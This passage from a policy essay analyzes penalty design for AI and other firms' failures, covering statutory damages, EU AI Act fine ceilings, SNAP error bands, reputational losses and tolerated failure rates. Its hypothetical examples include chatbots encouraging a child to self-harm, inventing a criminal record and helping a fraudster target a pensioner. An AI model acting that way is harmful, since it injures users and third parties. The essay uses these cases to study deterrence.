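The number of calls does not change what share of the damages is compensation. If an unwanted call does $1 of harm, $499 of every $500 goes beyond compensation, whether the company made one call or two million. The number of calls matters more for the other purposes of the $500. Some of it exists to make a lawsuit worthwhile for one person with a small loss, and a class action already does that by letting one lawsuit serve everyone. Larger awards also stop adding deterrence at some point, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Bankruptcy therefore acts as a cap even where the law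 sets none. ViSalus's lawyer called the award a "death sentence".

The main objection to a cap is that it helps the largest violators most. Simon quoted Easterbrook's Seventh Circuit opinion in *United States v. Dish Network L.L.C.* (2020), a case against a satellite broadcaster. Easterbrook wrote that a company whose penalty is enormous only because its violations are so numerous cannot complain about the result. If a court had capped ViSalus's liability at $139 million, the first 278,000 calls would have reached the cap at $500 each, and the other 1.57 million would have added nothing to the penalty. The average would have been $75 per call, or about $14 if the company had placed 10 million calls.

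Tallman tried to limit this problem by reserving the test for extreme cases, and noted that Congress could have capped the total but chose not to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits to Congress's Statutory Damages Authority* (2022), the ruling may still create a cap in practice, and the appeals courts are split, with some having suggested that only the amount per violation matters. California and Oregon are in the Ninth Circuit, so a federal court in either state would probably apply Tallman's test to a class action that claimed $1,000 for each of a chatbot's messages.

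The trial court has since avoided the constitutional question. In February 2024 it ordered notice to class members so that they could file claims. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, explains that the court expected no constitutional concern if 15% or fewer took part, which would limit the payout to about $139 million. The court added that some or all of the unclaimed money might go back to ViSalus. Klotz objects that the court never said why 15% would be acceptable.

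A low claims rate lowers the expected penalty per call but, unlike a cap, doesn't reduce it to zero for later calls. If recipients claim for 15% of calls and ViSalus keeps the rest of the money, each additional call costs it an expected $75, however many came before.

The DISH case also ended with a low penalty per call. The trial judge found about 66 million violations with a maximum penalty of $10,000 each, so she could have imposed $660 billion. She imposed $280 million, or about $4 per call. Easterbrook had no constitutional objection to that amount, but he sent it back because she had based it on the company's wealth, at 20% of a year's profits. He wanted her to start from the harm and multiply it to account for undetected violations. For instance, if a call does $1 of harm and regulators penalize one call in four, a $4 penalty gives the caller an expected cost of $1 per call. According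 to the Justice Department, DISH finally paid $210 million, about $3.20 per violation.

A judge who finds a total fine too high can reach the same lower figure by capping the number of failures penalized or by cutting the rate per failure. Cutting the rate deters better because the next failure still adds to the fine. But this holds only if firms expect the same rate next time. If they expect judges to keep adjusting the rate until the total looks reasonable, the total is effectively capped.

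### Ceilings in the EU AI Act

Legislatures can avoid much of this litigation by capping liability themselves. The US Truth in Lending Act limits a lender's total liability in a class action to $1 million or 1% of its net worth, whichever is less. The Illinois amendment on fingerprint scans caps liability per person, so the total can still grow with the number of people.

The EU's AI Act caps fines according to a firm's turnover, meaning its worldwide annual sales. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the Act's penalty articles as they stand after the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July regulation that amended the Act. The table applies those articles to a firm with a turnover of €10 billion.

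| Infringement | Ceiling (whichever is higher) | Firm with €10 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €700 million |
| Most other duties of providers and users | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |
| Infringements by providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |

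The first three rows come from Article 99, which is enforced mostly by national authorities. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies instead of the higher. The amended text extends this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms, except for prohibited practices.

Article 101 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for documents, or refuses access for an evaluation. The article sets no lower cap for small firms. As worded, a developer with €20 million in turnover could be fined €15 million, although the Commission must also consider proportionality.

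Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives August 2, 2025 as the start date for penalties in general and August 2, 2026 for fines on providers of general-purpose models. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) confirms that the later powers took effect on schedule. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A provider that fails to answer such a request can now be fined up to 3% of its turnover, even if its model has produced no harmful output.

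Below these ceilings, the Act does not set a fine for each failure. Under Article 99, authorities must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and, where appropriate, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. They must also consider whether the firm was negligent, what it gained, whether it reported the problem itself, and whether another authority has already fined it for the same conduct. Article 101 has a shorter list: the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the provider has made, for instance under a code of practice. The number of people affected isn't on that list, although it could presumably count toward gravity. One more failure may therefore increase the fine, but a firm cannot calculate by how much.

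A ceiling based on turnover partly addresses the complaint that caps favor the largest violators. If an authority in effect charged €1,000 for each person affected, a firm with a ceiling of €300 million would reach it at 300,000 people, and one with a ceiling of €15 million at 15,000. But turnover is a poor guide to the number of failures. A free chatbot with 100 million users and little revenue would reach its ceiling far sooner than an expensive product with a few thousand business customers. Neither article sets a joint ceiling for several infringements, so a provider that breaks two rules might face a separate 3% ceiling for each, in which case the unit of violation would also affect the total possible fine.

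### Error bands in US food aid

A threshold depends on the failure rate, so a larger program can have more failures before it pays anything. The United States is about to apply thresholds to the payment error rates of states that run SNAP, which helps people with low incomes buy food. The payment error rate is the share of benefit money that a state pays wrongly, counting both overpayments and underpayments. Reviewers estimate it from a sample of cases. USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department, announced in June that the national rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion.

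The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but under a 2025 law, states with high payment error rates will have to pay part of it from October 2027. According to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026), a state will pay 5% of the cost if its error rate is at least 6%, 10% if it is at least 8%, and 15% if it is at least 10%. States with rates above 13.32% get a delay of a year or two. The next table applies these bands to a state that distributes $1 billion in benefits a year.

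| Measured error rate | Wrong payments | What the state pays in fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | $59 million | nothing |
| 6.0% | $60 million | $50 million |
| 7.9% | $79 million | $50 million |
| 8.0% | $80 million | $100 million |
| 9.9% | $99 million | $100 million |
| 10.0% | $100 million | $150 million |
| 13.3% | $133 million | $150 million |
| 13.4% | $134 million | nothing |

The last $1 million of errors before the 6% line costs the state $50 million, and the next $19 million of errors adds nothing to that amount. A state at 7.9% would have to remove almost a quarter of its errors before it saved any money, while a state at 6.0% needs only a slight improvement. Nebraska's rate was 5.9%, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* (2026). By Brookings' count, nine states were below 6%, and six states and Washington, D.C., had rates high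 enough to qualify for a delay. The other 35 states may have to pay.

The delay rewards errors at the top of the scale. A state with an error rate of 13.3% could save $150 million in the first year by making slightly more errors. Few states could have acted on this in 2025, because Congress passed the law near the end of that fiscal year. But a state whose 2026 rate is above 13.32% gets a delay until fiscal 2030, so throughout fiscal 2026 a state just below that rate had a financial reason not to improve.

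In practice the steps are less sharp than the table suggests, because no state knows exactly where its measured rate will fall. APHSA, an association of state human services agencies, warns that the rates can fluctuate significantly. Suppose a state's measured rate is off by about one percentage point in a typical year (a standard error of one point). If its true rate is between 6% and 9%, each extra tenth of a point then adds between $2.2 million and $2.6 million to the expected bill. Since a tenth of a point is $1 million in wrong payments, the state expects to pay roughly $2.20 to $2.60 for each further dollar of error, which is close to a per-instance penalty. Near the top of the scale, however, more error can still lower the bill. At a true rate of 12.3%, an extra tenth of a point would reduce the expected first-year bill by about $3.4 million.

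The charge is a share of all of a state's benefits, so a state can also avoid it by leaving the program. Brookings reports that Alabama has publicly raised this possibility. The same law cuts the federal share of administrative costs from 50% to 25%, which leaves states with less money for the staff who find and prevent errors.

An AI firm would face similar incentives if a regulator set a maximum failure rate. At a limit of 10 failures per million conversations, a firm with 10 million conversations a month could have 100 failures without penalty, and a firm with a billion could have 10,000. Either firm could lower its rate by adding many easy conversations, without preventing any failures. The regulator would therefore have to decide which conversations to count as well as which failures.

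### Duties for each item and duties for the system

Some laws create a duty for each item, such as a phone call, an image or a payment, while others create a duty for the system, such as assessing risks or keeping adequate controls. DISH's case depended on this distinction. The company sold through several retailers and had not combined their lists of people who had asked not to be called again. It argued that this was one continuing failure, for which the statute allowed one penalty per day. At the maximum of $10,000 per penalty, the total would have been $3.65 million a year.

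Easterbrook rejected the argument because the rule prohibited calls to people who had opted out. Failing to combine the lists made such calls more likely but was not itself illegal. A company that never combined its lists but, by luck, never called anyone who had opted out would have complied with the rule.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 imposes an item duty on online platforms. When someone reports an intimate image of themselves published without their consent, including one made with AI, the platform has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Platforms have had to comply since May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty under the same penalty provision that applied to DISH's calls, which allows up to about $53,000 per violation.

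Suppose a platform receives 100,000 valid requests and meets the deadline for 99.9% of them. The 100 late removals could cost it up to $5.3 million. The Commission might also count each day an image stays online as a separate violation, since the failure continues, unlike a finished phone call. If all 100 images stayed up three days too long, the maximum would be about $16 million. The platform could respond that the Act penalizes a failure to "reasonably comply", and that a 99.9% success rate is reasonable.

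The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a system duty on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and they must take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check their compliance, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. A single harmful post does not breach the duty to reduce risks, but a platform can breach it without anyone having proved that a particular user was harmed.

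In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued for judging platforms by their error rates. She reasoned that platforms make so many moderation decisions that mistakes are inevitable, so the choice is how many mistakes to accept and of which kinds. Judging each post in isolation hides that choice. Her article *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) criticizes regulators for focusing on individual decisions and appeals instead of how platforms design and run their systems.

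To illustrate her argument, suppose 1,000 of a million posts are harmful. At one setting, a filter misses 100 of them and wrongly removes 5,000 lawful posts. At a stricter setting, it misses 50 and removes 20,000 lawful posts. An item duty that penalizes only missed posts makes the stricter setting look twice as good, although it removes 15,000 more lawful posts to catch 50 more harmful ones. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has this bias, since it penalizes late removals and protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith. A regulator that looked at both error rates would at least see this tradeoff.

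An item duty has advantages too. A 99.9% removal rate doesn't help someone whose intimate image is still online. That person can prove the failure with a screenshot and a copy of the request, whereas only the platform has the data to calculate its error rate. An average error rate can also hide a group of users whom the system serves badly, such as speakers of a less common language. And a system duty rarely imposes a fine for each additional failure, so a platform that has satisfied its auditors has little financial reason to remove one more image.

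Whether to penalize each failure or require a sound system may depend on whether the firm already knows about the item. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty begins only when somebody identifies a particular image, so a platform doesn't have to search billions of uploads to comply, and a penalty for each missed deadline seems fair. Nobody can report every failure in advance, so a duty to run a sound system is more realistic for unreported failures. A chatbot operator could have both a duty to act on a particular false accusation, once the person accused reports that the chatbot keeps repeating it, and a duty to run a sound system for false statements that nobody has yet reported.

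## Reputation as a penalty

A firm that has paid its fines and satisfied its auditors can still lose money when a failure becomes public. Customers may leave, investors may sell, and a regulator may withdraw a permit. These losses are a reputational penalty, and no law or contract sets their size in advance.

### From a failure to a lost customer

Most failures do not damage a firm's reputation. For that to happen, people outside the firm must find out about the failure and blame the firm, and some of them must be able to take away business or permission.

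Even a failure on the public record can go unnoticed. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of regulators' websites that found 20 algorithmic trading errors since 2010 attributable to AI-driven systems. None appeared in any of four prominent AI incident databases.

Suppose that in the running example, where 100 failures escape each month, an ordinary failure has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming known. If it does, there is a 1 in 10 chance that people blame the firm, and if they do, a 1 in 10 chance that enough of them leave to matter. The chance of all three is 1 in 10,000. For a reply that encourages a child to self-harm, the three chances might be 1 in 2, 1 in 2 and 2 in 5, or 1 in 10 overall. If the firm would lose $50 million in either case, its expected loss is about $500,000 a month from the 100 ordinary failures and $5 million from a single reply that encourages self-harm.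 Preventing that one reply would save 20 times as much as halving a month's ordinary failures, which would save about $250,000.

The number of failures still matters a little. Each ordinary failure adds about $5,000 to the expected loss, much as under a per-instance penalty. After a scandal, the next failure may add almost nothing, because the customers it would have driven away have already left. But a real firm doesn't know any of these chances, or how much it would lose.

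The firm can also reduce its expected loss by making failures harder to discover. Halving the chance that an ordinary failure becomes known reduces that loss about as much as halving the number of failures, but it does nothing for the people harmed.

### Measuring the loss with share prices

Economists usually estimate reputational losses with an event study. They work out how a firm's shares normally move with the market, then calculate the abnormal return, which is the actual return around an announcement minus the expected return. If a firm's shares normally move in line with the market but fall 2% when it rises 1%, the abnormal return is −3%, a loss of $30 million for a firm worth $1 billion. If the firm will have to pay $10 million in fines, damages and cleanup costs, researchers attribute the other $20 million to lost reputation.

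For environmental violations, subtracting legal penalties from the loss in market value leaves little to attribute to reputation. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that violators lost a significant amount of market value, but about as much as their legal penalties. Firms with larger legal penalties also lost more market value. They concluded that the law disciplines polluters much more than reputation does. A summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, reports that the study measured two-day abnormal returns around the first press report of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. It had documented fines for only 148 of these, so its comparison of market losses with fines covers less than a third of the cases.

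Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced this result for the original period and then repeated the analysis with newer data. Share prices fell by less in the newer cases, and the average reputational loss was again statistically insignificant.

### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

One likely reason is that most people who breathe polluted air aren't the polluter's customers. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used British financial penalties to test the distinction between harming customers and harming other people.

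The British data were unusually clean because investors learned almost everything from one announcement. British regulators at the time announced nothing until they had established misconduct and set the penalty, and private lawsuits rarely followed. In the United States, investors may hear about an investigation, a finding, a fine and private lawsuits over several years, so it is hard to know which days to measure.

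Armour and his coauthors began with 341 enforcement announcements from 2001 to early 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They removed 43 of these because news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unknown, or something else could have moved the price. The table shows the average abnormal return over three days for the remaining 40.

| Who suffered the harm | Cases | Average abnormal return |
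|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% (not statistically significant) |
| All cases | 40 | −1.68% |

The first group includes firms that sold unsuitable products, ran misleading advertisements or told the market important news too late. The second includes firms with weak controls against money laundering and firms that manipulated markets or failed to report transactions. Reputational losses were on average nearly nine times as large as the fines, but they were unrelated to the size of the individual fine. Larger firms lost a smaller share of their value.

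The third-party result is uncertain because it rests on only 14 cases, and the data would also be consistent with an average fall of about 2%. Armour and colleagues also suggest that investors may have welcomed the news that the regulator had found no wrong against customers. But pollution mostly harms third parties too, and the environmental studies cover far more cases.

A paying client who gets bad advice from an AI firm's chatbot can cancel their account. If the chatbot invents a criminal record for someone or helps a fraudster write to a pensioner, the victim may not be a customer and so may be unable to penalize the firm that way.

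### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Share prices show what publicity costs the firm that receives it, but publicity can also change how other firms behave. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied OSHA's press releases about workplaces that broke safety rules. From 2009, the agency issued one when the penalties from an inspection passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It told only its own staff about the cutoffs, so employers could not aim to stay just below them. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff should therefore have been similar on average, except that OSHA publicized only those above it. Johnson compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each group.

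After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers, and those workplaces also had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement. An earlier draft with the same title (Johnson, 2017) put the number at 40 or more, so the figure probably depends a lot on the method.

The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the research, adds that employers improved only where unions were strong. This is probably because workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions. Where unions were weak, people could read similar stories in the local paper but had less power to make an employer respond. Large business clients could perhaps put the same pressure on AI firms, since a bank or hospital can cancel a valuable contract and so has much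 more influence than one user of a free chatbot.

Whether OSHA publicized a case also depended on how inspectors counted violations, because the cutoff applied to the total penalty. At the current maximum penalty, three serious violations cited separately would total $49,650 and exceed the 2009 cutoff, but the same three grouped into one would fall below it.

### Waymo's tickets and Cruise's permits

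Two self-driving taxi companies in California had very different experiences with penalties charged per violation and with losing permission to operate. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024 and was fined $65,065. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports 4,178 tickets in 2025 and 4,131 more by mid-July 2026. The fines since January 2025 totaled $957,008, or about $115 per ticket.

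Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) links the increase in tickets to the growth of the fleet. Tickets seem to have grown somewhat faster than the fleet. They rose from about 80 a week in 2025 to about 145 a week in 2026, while the Bay Area fleet grew by about half in a year, to more than 1,200 vehicles. The 2026 fines still come to about $2 per vehicle per day. In summer 2026, state regulators allowed Waymo to expand its Bay Area service.

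Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo announced a recall in December 2025 to correct the software, and said the update had reached every affected vehicle by mid-November.

Most of the violations happened after that. On November 9, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore opened a review of whether the update had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The review covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The count is useful as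 evidence whatever the fine for each violation, because a single violation could be a rare error, but a series after a repair suggests that the repair failed.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its driverless permits after one collision. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the Cruise vehicle ran over the woman and stopped, but its sensors did not detect her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

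Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Employees had tried to show the agency a video that morning, but a technical problem kept the part with the dragging from playing. They handed over the video later that day but did not correct the report, and a second report ten days after the crash also left it out.

On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several grounds, including that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Fortune (2024) reports that the company replaced its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

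The fines came later and were small by comparison. Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty under a consent order with NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine, and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission. All three were for incomplete reporting, not the collision. The commission found that Cruise had failed to give it a full account for 15 days and fined it $7,500 for each day. Cruise had first offered $75,000. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, little more than twice Waymo's parking fines over 18 months.

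A badly parked car does far less harm than one that drags a pedestrian, so the two cases are not a controlled comparison. A closer parallel may be the Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an investigation into that crash in January 2026, but California still approved Waymo's expansion later that year. So a firm does not always lose its permits after a collision, and Cruise's reporting probably made a difference. KQED gives both safety and incomplete disclosure as reasons for the suspension, but nobody can say whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had reported the dragging at once.

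It is also unclear how much of Cruise's later decline resulted from the crash, since GM might have closed the business anyway. GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle unit* reports that Cruise had by then lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on less than $500 million in revenue. GM blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* notes that Cruise was already resuming operations.

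### Meta's share price after the New Mexico verdict

Meta's shares rose about 5% in after-hours trading following the $375 million New Mexico verdict in March 2026. The Associated Press' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) took this as a signal that shareholders were shrugging off the news. That may be right, but one price move is weak evidence of that.

Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a 5% rise added about $75 billion, or 200 times the penalty. Share prices respond when events differ from what investors expected. But even if investors had expected Meta to pay the $2 billion the state wanted, the smaller penalty would have justified a rise of only about 0.1%. Most of the increase must have had some other cause, such as unrelated company news, a rise in the whole market, or new expectations about the many similar lawsuits against Meta.

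Event studies reduce this problem by adjusting for the market and averaging over many announcements. In the British study, individual results typically differed from the average by about five percentage points, so a single 5% rise would not be very surprising even if verdicts like this one usually lowered share prices.

There seems to be no comparable event study of AI failures yet. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the method to news about what AI agents can do. Around one such event in February 2026, share prices fell most at companies whose revenues the technology most directly threatened, a result about competition rather than reputation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,705 database entries to classify publicly reported responses to AI failures, with categories that include legal enforcement, market controls, and "avoidance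 and denial". Since the entries come from public reports, they cannot show how often a failure costs a firm nothing because nobody noticed it.

### Why counted penalties are still needed

If reputational losses can be several times larger than fines, perhaps legislators could stop counting violations and let customers and investors punish careless firms. Customers can leave over a harm that no law mentions, and nobody has to decide whether to count violations by message or by session. Reputation can also work quickly. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, while the state commission's $112,500 fine took more than eight months (Claims Journal, 2024).

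But reputational penalties often depend on legal ones. The British firms' share prices fell after a regulator investigated them and announced penalties, and OSHA issued its press releases after inspections and fines. Without those investigations and inspections, investors and workers might never have learned about the violations. Replacing fines with reputational penalties could therefore weaken both kinds of penalty.

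Reputation also does little to deter harms that customers neither see nor suffer. Suppose an AI hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants. The employers who pay for the tool see a good shortlist and stay satisfied, and the applicants don't know why they were rejected, so the vendor loses no business. A penalty of $1,000 per wrongful rejection would cost the vendor $1 million, if an inspector or auditor found the errors.

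In a column for VoxEU, the British researchers concluded that regulatory penalties should be much greater for harm to third parties. For example, suppose a firm would take enough care if it expected a failure to cost it $10 million. If the victims are customers whose departure would cost it $9 million, a fine of $1 million is enough. If they are third parties and the firm would lose no business, the fine has to be $10 million.

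A regulator would struggle to make this deduction accurately because it cannot know in advance how many customers will leave. Even customers who are harmed may stay. For example, a teenager attached to a companion chatbot may keep using it after harmful replies, and the parents may never see the conversation.

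## How many failures each regime tolerates

A firm has a reason to keep paying for more prevention as long as avoiding the next failure costs less than the penalties and lost business it would cause. The tolerated failure rate is the rate at which the firm stops adding prevention. Calculating that rate requires a penalty schedule and a rough estimate of how quickly prevention costs rise as failures become rarer.

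### Fifty failures at any volume

Assume that every halving of the failure rate costs the same, so going from 100 failures a month to 50 costs as much as going from two to one. Cutting the rate from p₀ to p then costs A × ln(p₀/p), where ln is the natural logarithm and A sets how expensive prevention is. If A is $50,000 a month, each halving costs about $34,700 a month.

Let q be the chance that a failure leads to a penalty. If the firm doesn't check individual tasks, every failure escapes, and its expected monthly cost under a per-instance penalty is

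A × ln(p₀/p) + c × q × N × p.

The first term is the cost of prevention and the other is the expected penalty. The total is lowest where a small change in p alters both by the same amount. Setting the derivative, −A/p + c × q × N, to zero gives

p = A / (N × c × q).

The expected number of failures is N times this, or A/(c × q). In the running example, c is $1,000 and q is 1, so the firm accepts 50 failures a month. It starts with 100, so it spends $34,657 on prevention to halve that number. It then expects $50,000 in penalties, compared with $100,000 if it did nothing.

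The number of failures a firm tolerates here does not depend on its volume. A firm with a billion conversations a month and the same initial failure rate starts with 10,000 failures a month and also stops reducing them at 50. Its tolerated rate is 1 in 20 million, compared with 1 in 200,000 for the smaller firm, and it spends about $265,000 a month on prevention to reach that rate.

If only one failure in ten leads to a penalty, A/(c × q) rises to 500. The larger firm would then tolerate 500 failures. The smaller one has only 100 to begin with, so it would spend nothing and tolerate them all.

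Lost business, by contrast, reduces the number of failures the firm tolerates. In the earlier reputation example, each ordinary failure added about $5,000 to the firm's expected loss. Together with the $1,000 penalty, this lowers the tolerated number from 50 a month to about eight. A reply that encourages a child to self-harm had an expected cost of $5 million, so at the same prevention costs the firm would accept one every 100 months.

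### How much depends on the cost of prevention

A firm accepts 50 failures at any volume if each halving costs the same and the cost doesn't grow with traffic. Both assumptions are plausible for some repairs to a model or a filter, since one repair serves every conversation. They are less plausible once a firm has made the easy repairs, or if it relies on people to review conversations. The table shows how many failures a firm would accept under other assumptions, with each cost curve set so that the smallest firm stops at 50.

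| Conversations a month | Failures without prevention | Each halving costs the same | Each halving costs twice as much as the last | Cost grows in proportion to traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 50 | 158 | 500 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |

In the last column, the failure rate stays at 1 in 200,000 however large the firm becomes. A real firm probably falls between the extremes, and some failures may be impossible to remove no matter how much the firm spends.

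Engineers often set targets as rates instead. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a "failure budget" for AI systems, which allows five failures per 1,000 requests for a customer-facing chatbot and one per 1,000 for decisions about credit or medical triage. Serious failures count double or triple. If each conversation is one request, the firm with 10 million monthly conversations could have up to 50,000 failures a month within its budget. With a penalty of $1,000 per failure, that would cost the firm $50 million, so it would stop long before it used up the budget.

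### Almost none or all of them

Under a per-incident penalty, with q at 1, the firm's expected monthly cost is

A × ln(x₀/x) + R(1 − e^−x),

where x₀ is the number of failures it starts with and x the number it ends with. Setting the derivative to zero gives x × e^−x = A/R. With A at $50,000 and R at $10 million, two values of x satisfy this, about 0.005 and about 7.3. But 7.3 is a peak in the total cost, not a low point. The firm would pay about $10.1 million there, more than if it had done nothing.

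| Expected failures (x) | Prevention | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0 | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 10 | $115,129 | $9,999,546 | $10,114,675 |
| 1 | $230,259 | $6,321,206 | $6,551,465 |
| 0.1 | $345,388 | $951,626 | $1,297,014 |
| 0.005 | $495,174 | $49,875 | $545,049 |

Cutting failures from 100 to 10 a month costs $115,129 and saves only $454, because large savings come only when a month without failures becomes likely. A manager who can pay for only the first few halvings of the failure rate would do better to spend nothing, but one who can pay for the whole program should cut failures to 0.005 a month, or about one every 200 months.

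Whether the whole prevention program is worthwhile depends on A. If A is $1.3 million, each halving costs about $900,000, and the firm still aims for about 0.15 failures a month, at a total cost of $9.85 million. If A is $1.35 million, the lowest total cost it could achieve with prevention is about $10.2 million, so it spends nothing on prevention and accepts 100 failures a month. This 4% rise in the cost of prevention multiplies the number of failures by more than 600. Under a per-instance penalty, the same rise would increase the number of failures the firm tolerates by 4%.

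A small enough penalty has the same effect. With A back at $50,000, the firm gives up on prevention once the penalty R falls below about $378,000. A regulator who halved a $600,000 fine to be lenient could therefore lead the firm to stop all prevention.

On the steeper cost curve, where each halving costs twice as much as the last, the firm still chooses between a large program and none, but it no longer aims for near-perfection. At the $10 million penalty, it would accept about 0.7 failures a month, which means at least one failure in about half of all months.

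These figures also assume that failures are independent. If they all come from the bad update in the running example, the firm starts with 0.01 incidents a month instead of 100. It then pays to halve that rate once, to about 0.005. A per-instance penalty of $1,000 would have the same result, since the update's 10,000 failures would also cost the firm $10 million. The choice between the two schedules therefore matters much more for a model's background errors than for its rare breakdowns.

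### Raising the penalty for undetected failures

If each failure does $1,000 of harm, 50 failures a month is also the right number for society, because preventing one more would cost more than $1,000. But this holds only if the firm pays for every failure. If one in ten failures leads to a penalty, the firm acts as though each failure did $100 of harm.

The usual remedy, which Easterbrook recommended in the DISH case, is to set the penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of having to pay it. If the harm is $1,000 and the firm has a 10% chance of having to pay, the penalty should be $10,000, and the firm again stops at 50. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) did much to establish this reasoning in economics, though Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, finds versions of it in Beccaria and Bentham. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998)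 apply it to damages beyond compensation, which they think courts should ordinarily award only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

Yet Craswell, who calls this the "multiplier principle", argues that it is almost never necessary, because the chance of punishment usually depends on how badly someone behaves. A chatbot that fails 100 times a month is more likely to attract an investigation than one that fails 50 times. Suppose the chance of a penalty for each failure is proportional to the number of failures, so that it is 10% at 100 failures and 5% at 50. Preventing a failure then removes one possible penalty and also makes a penalty for each remaining failure slightly less likely. At 50 failures, the usual rule calls for a penalty of $20,000, but $10,000 is enough to make the firm reduce its failures to that level. A fixed penalty of $20,000 would make the firm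 reduce them to about 35, and it would spend more on preventing the last 15 than the harm they would have caused.

A court could avoid this by recalculating the multiplier for each defendant, but Craswell notes that few if any legal systems do so. American antitrust law triples the damages for every defendant.

The chance of detection is also hard to know, since nobody can count undetected failures. If a regulator assumes that one failure in ten leads to a penalty but the true rate is one in 100, a $10,000 penalty for $1,000 of harm gives the firm an expected penalty of only $100. When detection is very rare, the formula gives penalties so large that a court may refuse to impose them. At one in 1,000, the penalty for a false quotation would be $1 million, and a few dozen could bankrupt a small firm, after which further penalties would no longer deter it.

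### Price or prohibition

A firm that accepts 50 failures a month at $1,000 each is in effect buying them. *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a 1985 set of summaries from the Cato Institute, describes a 1984 article in which the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions. A price is what someone pays for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. The amount someone pays rises gradually as they do more of what is priced, but it jumps as soon as they do something subject to a sanction.

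People therefore respond differently to changes in the two. If c doubles from $1,000 to $2,000, the firm in the running example reduces its failures from 50 to 25. Now suppose a regulator forbids more than 50 failures a month, can count them exactly, and fines any firm above the limit $100,000. The firm pays $34,657 to get down to 50. Doubling the fine would not change its behavior, because it already complies, but lowering the limit to 25 would.

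Cooter recommended prices when officials can measure the harm but don't know the right amount of the activity, and sanctions when they know the right amount but cannot measure the harm in each case. A price seems reasonable for false legal citations, because the court time each one wastes is fairly easy to estimate and nobody knows how many an efficient legal profession would produce. Cooter also thought that some misbehavior should not be for sale, which seems to include a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm.

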